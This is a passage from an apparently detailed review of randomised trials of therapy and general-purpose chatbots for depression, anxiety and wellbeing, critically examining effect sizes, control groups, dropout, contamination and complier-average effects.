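Of the people who had received personal advice, 75.6% reported following it, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. The chatbot's access to personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

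| Difference in wellbeing | Estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All advice groups compared with hobby chat, immediately afterwards | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| All advice groups compared with hobby chat, after two to three weeks | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |
| Personalised compared with non-personalised advice, after two to three weeks | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Personalised advice compared with hobby chat, after two to three weeks | 0.00 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

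Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had lower wellbeing than people who had discussed a hobby. At least part of this gap arose because chatting about hobbies briefly lifted people's wellbeing. Thinking about an illness or an unhappy marriage for 20 minutes may also lower anyone's mood for a while, even if it is useful. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the advice made people feel worse.

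The difference had disappeared by the follow-up. The interval rules out an advantage of more than 0.04 over hobby chat. If the combined score has a standard deviation of about 1, as such scores usually do, that is far below what people would call a small effect. The trial is good evidence that a single conversation about a problem has no more lasting benefit than one about a hobby.

The paper's title goes further and states that AI advice does not improve wellbeing. The trial can't show that, because every group talked to an AI. If both kinds of conversation had helped equally, or harmed equally, the difference between them would have been zero. Luettgau and colleagues report that wellbeing returned to roughly its starting level in both groups, which suggests that neither kind of conversation had a lasting effect. But no group went without a conversation, so nobody knows whether wellbeing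 would have stayed level anyway. In the Flourish trial, for example, positive feelings fell among students on the waitlist as the term went on.

Hobby chat was not inert either. The chatbot gave about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange, and most people reported following some of it. People who followed advice rated it as equally helpful in both groups, and in each group their wellbeing improved more than that of people who didn't. But people chose whether to follow advice, so this doesn't show that following it helped.

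All participants knew they were talking to an AI, and they used the same model for the same length of time, so novelty and attention were similar across groups. This makes hobby chat a good placebo for testing whether discussing a problem helps. It can't serve as a placebo for testing whether talking to an AI helps, because the hobby group also talked to one. Lutz and colleagues recommend adding a waitlist or usual-care group when a control may not be inert. This study could have added a tenth group that only answered the questionnaires and an eleventh that wrote about a problem for 20 minutes.

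The result also comes from people who had a single conversation and mostly hadn't been looking for help, so it is little evidence about someone who turns to a chatbot every night for months.

### ChatGPT as the comparison: ChatMind and Nancy

Two trials have compared a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT and with no product. This design can test whether therapy training adds anything to a general-purpose chatbot, and whether either chatbot is better than no product.

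Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, tested ChatMind, an app that uses solution-focused therapy, in which the client looks for small practical steps towards a goal. The trial covered 147 English-speaking adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. The 44 people in the ChatMind group were to complete nine sessions in three weeks. Another 60 were to talk to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them for at least ten minutes, three times a week. The remaining 43 answered the questionnaires and agreed not to use any chatbot for psychological help.

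The paper calls this last group an assessment-only control, but its members knew they would get ChatMind after three weeks, so they were in effect on a waitlist. The instruction to avoid chatbots may also have made a few of them stop using ones they normally used.

| Outcome (range) | ChatMind compared with control | ChatGPT compared with control | ChatMind compared with ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
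| Depression, PHQ-9 (0 to 27) | 2.7 points better | 2.5 points better | 0.2 points better |
| Depression and its effect on daily life, ODSIS (0 to 20) | 1.1 points better | 0.5 points better | 0.6 points better |
| Anxiety, GAD-7 (0 to 21) | 2.0 points better | 1.4 points better | 0.6 points better |
| Wellbeing, WHO-5 (0 to 25) | 0.6 points better | 1.0 point better | 0.4 points worse |

Only the PHQ-9 differences from the control group were statistically significant, with effect sizes of 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Both effects are larger than the average for unguided apps, but there are several reasons to doubt them.

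ChatMind's result was barely statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.046 after the team corrected for its eight preregistered comparisons. The team used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction. Ordinary two-tailed tests would have given a corrected p-value of about 0.09. The ODSIS, which also measures depression, showed no significant benefit.

Kuta and colleagues did not preregister a hypothesis comparing ChatGPT with the control group. They label this comparison exploratory and did not correct it for multiple tests. Its p-value of 0.02 is therefore not enough to conclude that ChatGPT reduces depression.

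The control group got slightly worse, by 0.6 points on the PHQ-9, which accounts for about a quarter of each chatbot's apparent benefit. Waiting may have held people back, or the change could be due to chance, but a group of 43 is too small to tell.

Many participants never answered the final questionnaire. According to the paper's text, 64% of the ChatMind group, 60% of the ChatGPT group and 65% of the control group answered it, but a table lists dropout of 66%, 47% and 44%, which can't be reconciled with those figures. The 95% confidence interval for ChatMind's benefit on the PHQ-9 runs from 0.6 to 4.7 points. With 36% of ChatMind users missing, the interval would include zero if those people did only 1.7 points worse than the statistical model assumes. With 66% missing, 0.9 points would be enough.

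ChatGPT users appeared more likely to complete all nine sessions (38 of 60, compared with 17 of 44 ChatMind users). But the researchers measured completion differently in the two groups. For ChatMind, they used records of the sessions that people started, while ChatGPT users confirmed each week that they had done their task. ChatMind users also had to enter a promotional code to get access. The gap may reflect these differences more than people's preferences.

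The trial was too small to show that the two chatbots are equally good. The team calculated that 16 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 1.24, a figure based on an earlier trial of therapy with a human. Few psychological treatments have effects that large, and none of the app reviews suggests one. Even if everyone had answered, groups of 44 would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.6 or larger. Kuta and colleagues describe the trial as a pilot that was not meant to detect small effects. On the PHQ-9, its results are compatible with ChatMind being anywhere from 2.6 points better than ChatGPT to 2.2 points worse.

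A larger trial found a clear difference between a counselling chatbot and ChatGPT. The preprint *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested Nancy, a chatbot built on a language model for psychological counselling. The trial randomly assigned 501 Mandarin-speaking adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety to Nancy, ChatGPT, an e-book about mental health or a waitlist. After 28 days, depression scores on the PHQ-9 had fallen by 2.1 points more with Nancy than with ChatGPT (d = 0.44), and anxiety scores had fallen by 1.6 points more.

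This does not contradict the ChatMind trial, because an advantage of 2.1 points is within that trial's wide margin of error. Nancy and ChatMind are also different products, so one could be better than ChatGPT even if the other isn't.

Nancy's advantage probably did not come from greater warmth. Its users rated its empathy at 35.5 on average, and ChatGPT's users rated ChatGPT's at 34.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Better therapeutic technique could explain the result, and so could expectation, if people hoped for more from a specialised counselling program than from a chatbot that anyone can use. The benefit appeared on the symptom scales, but positive and negative feelings did not differ significantly between the groups.

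The other two groups make the result harder to interpret. Nancy beat the waitlist by 2.95 points and the e-book by 5.81, so people with the e-book did almost three points worse than people who got nothing. With about 125 people per group, chance is an unlikely explanation. It also seems unlikely that reading about mental health for a month does so much harm, and in the app trials active controls usually do better than waitlists. People may have been disappointed to get a book when others got a chatbot, or the people who felt better may have stopped answering. If something like this distorted one group's results, it may have affected the other groups too.

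By the same subtraction, ChatGPT beat the waitlist by only 0.8 points, compared with 2.5 in the ChatMind trial. If the 0.8 is about as precise as Nancy's own comparison with the waitlist, the precision-weighted average of the two results is about 1.3 points. That is close to the 1.4-point average for unguided apps, which were mostly tested against similarly weak comparisons. The 1.3 points still include any benefit people got from having something to use and expecting it to help, and any harm the others suffered from waiting. Neither trial compared ChatGPT with a convincing placebo, so the conversations themselves could account for anything from none to most of the difference.

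## Do therapy chatbots do better than earlier apps?

Therapy chatbots do not clearly do better than earlier apps. They usually reduce depression more than a waitlist does, and the benefit is about the same as that of unguided apps or somewhat larger. They have also done better than e-books, but results against more demanding alternatives are mixed. In the Limbic trial, for example, a chatbot app had no advantage over a workbook. Trials of two newer products, Therabot and Kai, reported larger benefits than the average app trial, but both results depend heavily on what happened in the comparison group.

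### From Woebot to Therabot

Woebot was one of the first therapy chatbots tested in a randomised trial. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) reports the trial, which recruited 70 young adults from a US university community. For two weeks, 34 talked to Woebot, while the other 36 got a link to a government e-book about depression. Afterwards the Woebot group scored 2.5 points lower on the PHQ-9 (d = 0.44), but anxiety did not differ between the groups.

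The trial had many of the weaknesses of early app trials. Dropout was 31% in the e-book group and 9% in the Woebot group. The team did not register the trial, on the grounds that it had recruited students rather than patients, although nearly half of the students reported moderately severe or severe depression. Some of the team worked at Woebot Labs, the chatbot's maker. The team calculated that 70 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.4, but the rule of 16/d² gives 200. The team adjusted for starting scores, which reduces the number needed, but rarely by that much.

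Therabot, unlike Woebot, is generative. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025), the Dartmouth team recruited 210 US adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The team gave 106 Therabot and put 104 on a waitlist for eight weeks. The app prompted its users every day for the first four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for the next four. Dartmouth College funded the work.

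Over four weeks, Therabot's users improved by an average of 6.13 points on the PHQ-9, while people on the waitlist improved by 2.63, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). The 3.5-point difference is an effect size of 0.7 if the standard deviation is 5. Anxiety and eating disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot, and its users still had lower scores than the waitlist group after eight weeks.

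Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), reports a larger figure, a 51% reduction in symptoms among Therabot users with depression. That includes improvement that would have happened without Therabot. At four weeks, the waitlist group had improved 43% as much as the Therabot group. If that ratio also held when the team measured the 51% reduction, Therabot itself caused a reduction of about 29%.

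An effect of 0.7 is still well above the averages for unguided apps, which were 0.56 against inactive controls in the 2017 review and 0.46 in trials among people with depression. Therabot may be better than those apps. Heavier use could also explain the difference, since Therabot's users averaged more than six hours with it, six times as long as Limbic Care's users spent on their app over six weeks. Therabot's users also began with substantial symptoms, which may have contributed by leaving more room for improvement.

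Chance could also explain the gap. Even if all 210 participants had contributed to the depression result, the margin of error would be about 0.27 in either direction, so the trial is compatible with an effect of 0.43. The true margin is probably wider, because some participants joined for anxiety or eating problems.

Nobody in the Therabot trial received outpatient therapy, although Nicholas Jacobson, its senior author, compared the results with those of the best outpatient therapy. For comparison, psychotherapies for depression have an average effect of 0.95 against waitlists in the review by Cuijpers and colleagues. Jacobson's laboratory built Therabot, so the trial still needs an independent replication. Heinz and colleagues themselves call for a comparison with an active control.

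### Kai: two papers, one trial

Kai is a commercial chatbot that people use through WhatsApp or iMessage. It combines open conversation with exercises from several kinds of therapy, daily check-ins and reminders. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, April 2026) reports a trial of 995 distressed university students in Israel, almost five times as many participants as in Therabot's trial. For 12 weeks, 336 students used Kai, 331 attended weekly group therapy and 328 were on a waiting list.

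At the end, the Kai group scored 2.15 points lower on the GAD-7 anxiety scale than the waitlist group and 2.17 points lower than the therapy group. Its depression score was 1.99 points lower than the waitlist group's.

*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed in July and is evidently about the same trial. Both papers belong to one registry entry and describe the same three groups over the same 12 weeks. The average age is identical, and the differences between groups on anxiety and depression match to within a tenth of a point. The July paper gives 977 as the number of students randomised without explaining why the other 18 are missing, and it does not cite the April paper, so a reader could easily mistake it for independent confirmation.

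The July paper is useful because it gives each group's average scores. The table shows them at the start and after 12 weeks, with the change in brackets.

| Outcome | Kai | Group therapy | Waitlist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 7.22 to 6.31 (−0.91) | 7.47 to 8.65 (+1.18) | 7.50 to 8.66 (+1.16) |
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 7.64 to 6.72 (−0.92) | 8.15 to 7.88 (−0.27) | 7.91 to 8.90 (+0.99) |
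| Symptoms of post-traumatic stress | 4.25 to 3.51 (−0.74) | 4.39 to 3.81 (−0.58) | 4.57 to 4.04 (−0.53) |
| Wellbeing (WHO-5, multiplied by four) | 54.9 to 61.4 (+6.5) | 52.4 to 53.1 (+0.7) | 53.0 to 50.4 (−2.6) |

Anxiety fell by less than a point among Kai's users. They ended about two points better off than the waitlist group, but more than half of that gap arose because the waitlist group got worse. Dividing by the standard deviation at the start gives an effect size of 0.43 for the whole gap and only 0.19 for the Kai group's improvement alone.

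### Why did the other students get worse?

Anat Shoshani, the lead author, points out in HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, that the trial took place during a prolonged period of stress in Israel. If that stress is the reason, the comparison is still fair, because randomisation exposes all the groups to the same events. But Kai would then have mainly protected students from getting worse, and there might be less for it to prevent in a calmer year.

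The stress of a national crisis does not explain everything in the table, though, because one would expect it to move all the symptoms in the same direction. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress fell slightly in all three groups, including the waitlist, where anxiety and depression rose.

Another surprising result is that of the 110 waitlisted students who started with a GAD-7 score of 10 or more, only eight (7%) were below 10 after 12 weeks. Scores fluctuate, so some people who start above a threshold usually drop below it without help. On the post-traumatic stress questionnaire, 25 of 46 waitlisted students (54%) dropped below the threshold. In the Kai group, 52 of 92 students (57%) dropped below the anxiety threshold.

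Disappointment is another possible explanation. These students had volunteered because they were distressed, and those on the waitlist had to wait about six months, until after the final follow-up. In the review by Tong and colleagues, by contrast, people on waitlists for digital programmes improved by 0.29 standard deviations. But waiting can't explain why anxiety rose just as much in group therapy. All the scores came from questionnaires, and students knew which group they were in when they answered, so some may have answered more gloomily because they had hoped to get the new chatbot.

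Kai's advantage over group therapy on anxiety needs careful interpretation, because the therapy had no measurable effect on anxiety compared with the waitlist. The therapy beat the waitlist on depression by only 1.25 points, an effect size of about 0.24. Each psychologist led a group of about 20 students, which left little time for each student. The average student attended 10.3 of the 12 sessions, so poor attendance does not explain the weak results. Kai reduced depression by 0.65 points more than group therapy, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Shoshani also advises against reading the trial as evidence that AI is better than therapy.

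### How far can the Kai result be trusted?

The trial had more than 320 students in each group, so a two-point difference in anxiety is far too large to put down to chance and would remain significant after any reasonable correction for multiple outcomes. Someone with no connection to the company randomised the students, and the analysts did not know which group was which.

Dolan (2026) notes in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* that Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai. The ISRCTN registry entry, *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), describes the study as self-funded. As with Flourish, Shoshani's connection to the company is a reason to check the details, and the registration has two problems.

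The first is that the researchers registered the trial on 12 May 2025, after it had begun. The April paper gives 1 April as the start of the trial, and the July paper gives 10 April as the start of data collection. The delay matters less than it did for Flourish, because no student could have finished the 12 weeks before late June. The researchers therefore fixed their outcomes before any final results existed.

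The other problem is that both papers omit a primary outcome. The entry lists six, including use of alcohol and other substances, which it predicts Kai will reduce. The April paper names only five, leaving out substance use, and the July paper reports the same five. The omission doesn't undermine the anxiety result, but readers can't tell whether the prediction about substance use failed.

Dropout was similar in the three groups. Three months after the programme, 64.4% of the students in the July paper answered the follow-up, and Kai's advantage over the waitlist in anxiety was still 2.0 points. About 35% of the Kai group was missing. To cancel the benefit, those students would need to have done 5.7 points worse than similar students who answered. A difference of 3.5 points would be enough to make it statistically insignificant. The result is more robust to dropout than the ChatMind trial's,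 where a difference of 1.7 points or less would have been enough.

Students used Kai on three days a week on average, and 61% were still active in the last week. The July paper reports 82 minutes of use a week, which seems to be estimated from the number of words students wrote, because the figure equals the word count divided by 20 in every subgroup. If it is roughly right, the average student spent 16 hours with Kai, about as long as the average student spent in group therapy. The treatments would then have differed more in when students could use them than in total time, since Kai was available whenever a student felt anxious.

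Lonelier students benefited more from Kai. Its advantage in anxiety was 2.9 points among students with high loneliness and 1.1 points among those with low loneliness. The researchers had predicted this in the registry entry, which makes it more convincing than a pattern found afterwards. Lonelier students' anxiety also improved more with group therapy, so the reason may have more to do with company or attention than with AI.

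They also wrote about twice as much to Kai, and the July paper suggests that they improved more because they used it more. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and, as in the app trials, improvement may have led to more use instead.

### Patients waiting for therapy

People on a waiting list for therapy are harder to recruit than students. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* tested Wysa among patients in part of London whom doctors and others had referred to Talking Therapies, the British health service's programme for depression and anxiety. The researchers invited 625 patients, randomised 76, two thirds of them to Wysa, and lost 30 before the 12 weeks ended.

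Depression scores changed by almost the same amount in both groups, 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. With only 46 people remaining, the margin of error is about three points in either direction, so Wysa could have helped as much as Therabot seemed to, or not at all. The low number of patients who joined may be the more important finding. Participants found the app easy to use and appreciated having something to turn to, but its limited conversation put some of them off.

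### What the meta-analyses find

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 1,301 participants. The average effect on depression was d = −0.40, where a negative number means fewer symptoms in the chatbot group. For anxiety it was −0.03, with a confidence interval that rules out a benefit larger than about 0.15. An earlier narrative review of 14 studies, *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, similarly found short-term gains for depression and mixed results for anxiety.

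The chatbots' effect of 0.40 on depression, compared with 0.28 for apps, depends heavily on small trials. When trials disagree, the usual method of averaging gives small ones nearly as much weight as large ones. Yuan and colleagues also divided the ten trials into two groups, and found an effect of 0.25 for scripted chatbots and 0.27 for generative ones. Both figures are smaller than the overall 0.40, even though every trial belongs to one of the two groups, probably because the team weighted the trials in these subgroups mainly by size. Combining all ten trials in that way gives an effect of about 0.25, which is no better than the average app.

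The comparison groups show the same problem. In the app trials, effects were largest against waitlists, but here the order is different.

| Comparison group | Trials | Participants | Effect on depression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Book or e-book | 5 | 312 | −0.53 |
| Waitlist | 3 | 814 | −0.19 |
| Conventional care | 2 | 175 | −0.09 |

A book is probably at least as strong a comparison as nothing. The trials that used books were much smaller, averaging 62 people each, and four of the five tested students or other young people. The largest of the ten trials, with 487 adults in Malawi, compared a chatbot with a waitlist and found an effect of only −0.07. A statistical test also suggested that smaller trials had more favourable results, though trim-and-fill, a method that estimates results missing from the literature, added none.

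Yuan and colleagues rate the certainty of their evidence as low for both depression and anxiety, using GRADE, a standard system for judging how likely a pooled result is to be close to the truth. Participants knew which group they were in, several trials did not report clearly whether recruiters could predict which group the next person would join, and results for depression varied widely. The 95% prediction interval for depression runs from −1.09 to 0.30, so the true effect in a new trial could be anywhere from a large benefit to a small harm.

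A second meta-analysis seems to contradict the first on anxiety. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers only university students. Compared with waitlists and other undemanding controls, chatbots had an effect of −0.41 on depression and −0.44 on anxiety. But these averages come from only three and four trials respectively, none of which are among the ten that Yuan and colleagues pooled. Both averages include the Kai trial, which is large enough to dominate them and whose waitlist group got worse. Shao and colleagues rate this evidence as low in certainty.

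Yuan and colleagues offer a possible reason why the older trials showed no benefit. Treatment for anxiety often relies on exposure, in which people gradually face what they fear, and only one of the ten trials included it. Kai's users could also get help at the moment they felt anxious. Either explanation could be right, but so could a simpler one, that Kai looked good because its comparison groups did badly.

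Shao and colleagues also pooled two trials that compared a problem-solving chatbot called MYLO with ELIZA, a version of a 1960s program that mainly rephrases what people type as questions. ELIZA comes close to a placebo conversation, which is hard to design. MYLO did no better than ELIZA, and the point estimates slightly favoured ELIZA, by 0.17 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety. However, the confidence intervals include a large advantage for either program, and Shao and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low.

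### Do generative chatbots do better than scripted ones?

The similar effects of −0.25 and −0.27 in the meta-analysis by Yuan and colleagues are weak evidence that generative AI adds nothing, because only two of the ten trials tested generative chatbots, and neither Therabot nor Kai was among them. The trials also differed in their participants, length and comparison groups, any of which could hide a difference between the two kinds of software.

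A better test gives people the same product with and without generative AI. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a 2023 trial that compared two such versions of Woebot among 160 adults. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had which version, which largely removes the problem of unequal expectations. However, the trial lasted only two weeks, and with about 80 people per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in symptoms only if the difference was at least about 0.45 standard deviations. A realistic gain from better conversation would be much smaller.

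Chatbots can also be withdrawn before researchers establish how well they work. *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, a 2026 trial that used Woebot, notes that the app has since gone off the market. Evidence about a discontinued chatbot is useful to people now only if its successors work in a similar way.

### What the results imply for ChatGPT

Therapy chatbots and general-purpose chatbots may use very similar software. Flourish ran on OpenAI models, and Amanda was GPT-4o with special instructions. If such a product helps people, then the technology behind ChatGPT can produce helpful conversations. But the trials tested a whole service, not just a language model, so they don't establish whether the ordinary ChatGPT app helps the people who use it.

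People provided part of that service. Therabot's staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. Clinicians reviewed messages flagged by Kai's software and could contact the student. Michael Heinz, who led the Therabot trial, said in Dartmouth's announcement that no generative AI is ready to operate fully on its own in mental health. The safety record of a supervised chatbot therefore can't be assumed to hold for an unsupervised one.

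The participants and their use of the product differed too. Kai's researchers excluded students who were acutely suicidal, in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, but students in all these groups can use ChatGPT. The researchers encouraged the remaining students to use Kai at least three times a week. Most of the Belgian students who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health did so rarely, and occasional conversations may not have the same effect as a 12-week programme.

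The trials that included ChatGPT give a rough estimate of how much of a therapy chatbot's benefit ChatGPT also provides. ChatGPT achieved over 90% of ChatMind's advantage over its control group on the PHQ-9, but only about a quarter of Nancy's advantage over the waitlist. Both shares are imprecise, but if a therapy chatbot has an effect of 0.4 against a waitlist, they imply an effect between 0.1 and 0.4 for ChatGPT.

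Disappointing results for therapy chatbots do not automatically apply to general-purpose chatbots either. Limbic Care did not beat a workbook, but that is evidence about one way of teaching cognitive behavioural exercises. People who use ChatGPT to rehearse a difficult conversation with their boss, or to find out whether a symptom is normal, may get a benefit that no therapy chatbot was designed to provide, or they may get no benefit.

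## How can a trial work when the control group already uses chatbots?

Researchers can often keep a new therapy chatbot from the control group, but they can't stop people with phones from using ChatGPT. When people in a control group use the tested product or something like it, researchers call this contamination. It makes the two groups more alike, so the measured effect is smaller than the product's true effect.

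Many people who join a trial already use chatbots. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 adults representative of the UK population. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 8% did so weekly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a ChatGPT trial that 981 people completed. Of these, 47% already used ChatGPT in text form at least a few times a week.

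Older trials give little guidance on how bad the problem will be. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* found that contamination in mental health trials was often modest, though it varied widely and researchers seldom reported it. But control participants can use ChatGPT for free, whereas they can't easily get a course of psychotherapy. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* points out that control participants learn about a treatment's possible benefits when they enrol, so joining a trial may even prompt some of them to try a chatbot.

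### How contamination hides an effect

Suppose that using a chatbot improves wellbeing by 0.3 standard deviations. If everyone in the treatment group used one and nobody in the control group did, the groups would differ by 0.3, and the rule of 16/d² gives 178 people per group. Now suppose that 80% of the treatment group and 50% of the control group use a chatbot. The average benefit is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 in the treatment group and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 in the control group, so the measured difference is

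0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09.

To detect an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, the trial needs 16 / 0.09², or about 1,975 people per group. A team that recruited only 178 per group, about one eleventh as many, would have about a one in seven chance of a statistically significant result. The team would probably report that the chatbot made no difference, even though everyone who used it benefited.

A trial needs more people when its control group also uses chatbots, because halving the difference in use between the groups quadruples the required sample. If 60% of the treatment group and 50% of the control group used a chatbot, an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would shrink to a difference of 0.03 between the groups, and the trial would need nearly 18,000 people per group.

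One common remedy is to randomise whole schools or clinics instead of individuals, so that treated and untreated people rarely meet. Torgerson discusses this in *Contamination in trials*. Randomising groups works best when people would otherwise pick up the treatment from each other, as they might with dietary advice. It would do little to stop students at a control school from using ChatGPT, which they already have. It also reduces statistical power. In the simulations in *Contamination in trials of educational interventions*, trials that randomised individuals were usually more powerful than trials that randomised groups, despite the contamination.

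### Working back to the effect of use

If researchers record who used a chatbot, they can divide the difference in wellbeing by the difference in uptake:

0.09 / (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.3.

This works because randomisation gives both groups the same mix of people. In the example, half of each group would use a chatbot whatever the researchers did, and a fifth would not use one even if offered it. Their average outcomes are the same in both groups, so the difference comes entirely from the remaining 30%, who use a chatbot only if they are in the treatment group. If they gain 0.3 on average, the groups differ by 30% of that, or 0.09. Statisticians call the 0.3 gain the complier average causal effect, because it applies to people whose chatbot use follows their assignment.

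The calculation depends on several assumptions. Researchers must assign the offer at random, and the offer must change how many people use a chatbot. There must be nobody who would use a chatbot only if they are not offered one, for instance out of annoyance at being left out. One participant's use must not affect another's wellbeing. The offer must affect wellbeing only by changing whether people use a chatbot.

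The last assumption is the easiest to break. Suppose the researchers send the treatment group friendly daily reminders, and the reminders alone improve wellbeing by 0.03. The measured difference becomes 0.12, and dividing by 0.3 gives 0.4 instead of 0.3, so an error of 0.03 in the difference becomes an error of 0.1 in the estimated effect. The assumption also fails if the offer leads existing users to talk to a chatbot every day instead of once a month, because their wellbeing may change even though they are still recorded as users.

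The division also doesn't make up for a small sample, because it enlarges the margin of error along with the estimate. With 178 people per group, the estimate would be 0.3, plus or minus about 0.7.

*Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a hospital trial that used this method. The researchers offered some patients free access to a chatbot before their consultation, and these patients used it before 998 of 5,828 visits (17%). Control patients had no access. The researchers therefore have to multiply the effect of the offer by almost six to get the effect of use. Patients who used the chatbot were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital, and the result applies to people like them.

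This limit is more serious in a trial of ChatGPT. The measured difference will be 0.09 whether the half of participants who use a chatbot anyway gain 0.6 from it or lose 0.6. The division gives the effect on people who used a chatbot only because of the trial, not on those who were already using one every night.

### Which question does each design answer?

Researchers have four ways to create a difference between groups when chatbots are common.

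| Design | What chance decides | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Giving access to non-users | Who gets the chatbot | What happens when people start using it? |
| Encouraging use | Who gets a request or reminder to use it | What does it do for people who use it only when prompted? |
| Changing the product | Which version each user gets | Which version is better for its users? |
| Deactivation | Who stops using it for a time | What happens when existing users stop? |

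The first design still works for products that most people have never tried. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, 72% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day either talking to the companion app Replika or playing word games. Participants earned bonuses for regular use and uploaded time-stamped screenshots to prove it, and both groups did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week. After 21 days, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. But with 155 people left at the end, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 or larger.

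The first design is becoming impractical for ChatGPT. Adults who have never used it are a shrinking and probably unusual group, and some of them will start during the trial.

A trial can encourage one group to use a chatbot without denying one to the other. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) comes close to this design. For five weeks, the researchers asked one group to use an AI for social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day, while a second group, balanced on gender, AI use and mental health, used AI as usual. The study tracked attachment to the AI, but a trial could track wellbeing in the same way. However, a gentle request changes few people's behaviour, and an insistent one, with payments and daily reminders, may affect wellbeing directly.

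Contamination matters much less when a company changes its chatbot for a randomly chosen group of users, because both groups are supposed to be using a chatbot. OpenAI could, for example, make ChatGPT more likely to encourage half of its users to call a friend. Such a trial could be very large, but it could not show whether ChatGPT is better than no chatbot.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion report to the paper by Fang and colleagues, says users should be told about experiments on emotional wellbeing and opt in to them. It adds that the platform has little information about its users and can't control what they talk about. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab therefore recruited 2,539 outside participants and gave them specially configured ChatGPT accounts to use for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Only 981 finished. The study randomly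 assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have daily conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject.

Even here, the groups overlapped. The paper describes the voice groups as restricted to voice, but the companion report explains that platform limitations meant they could also type. Because every group used ChatGPT, the average fall in loneliness over the four weeks could have come from holidays or the change of season, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

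Companies also change their products for everyone at once. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Because users did not choose the date, *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) used it to study how their searching changed. Researchers could study wellbeing in a similar way, but anything else that happened that month would affect the comparison. If a company released a feature to a random half of its users a month early, the other half would serve as a control group.

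### Why stopping is not the reverse of starting

Even if giving up ChatGPT makes people less lonely, taking it up may not have made them lonelier by the same amount, for several reasons.

A change in habit can be hard to reverse. Suppose a woman used to phone her sister about problems at work, and now asks ChatGPT instead. If she gives it up for two weeks, she may start phoning again, or her sister may have found other people to talk to. She may also be irritable for a few days because her routine has changed, though she didn't feel this way when she first tried the chatbot.

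Trials that ask people to start using a chatbot also involve different people from trials that ask users to stop. Many new users will lose interest within a week, while established users have found a reason to stay. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that, four weeks after the trial by Guingrich and Graziano ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. People who had been given a companion for three weeks evidently hadn't come to rely on it as some long-term users do.

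Some effects also depend on what other people are doing. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found that college students' mental health worsened when Facebook reached their campuses in 2004 and 2005. Students on the same campus started using it at about the same time. A student who quits alone today still has friends who make their plans online, and she is quitting a different product, since the original Facebook had no news feed.

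When a trial tells its control group to avoid chatbots, as the ChatMind trial did, some controls may have to stop using one. The trial then partly compares starting the tested chatbot with stopping another, so its result can mix the two effects.

### Two weeks without AI

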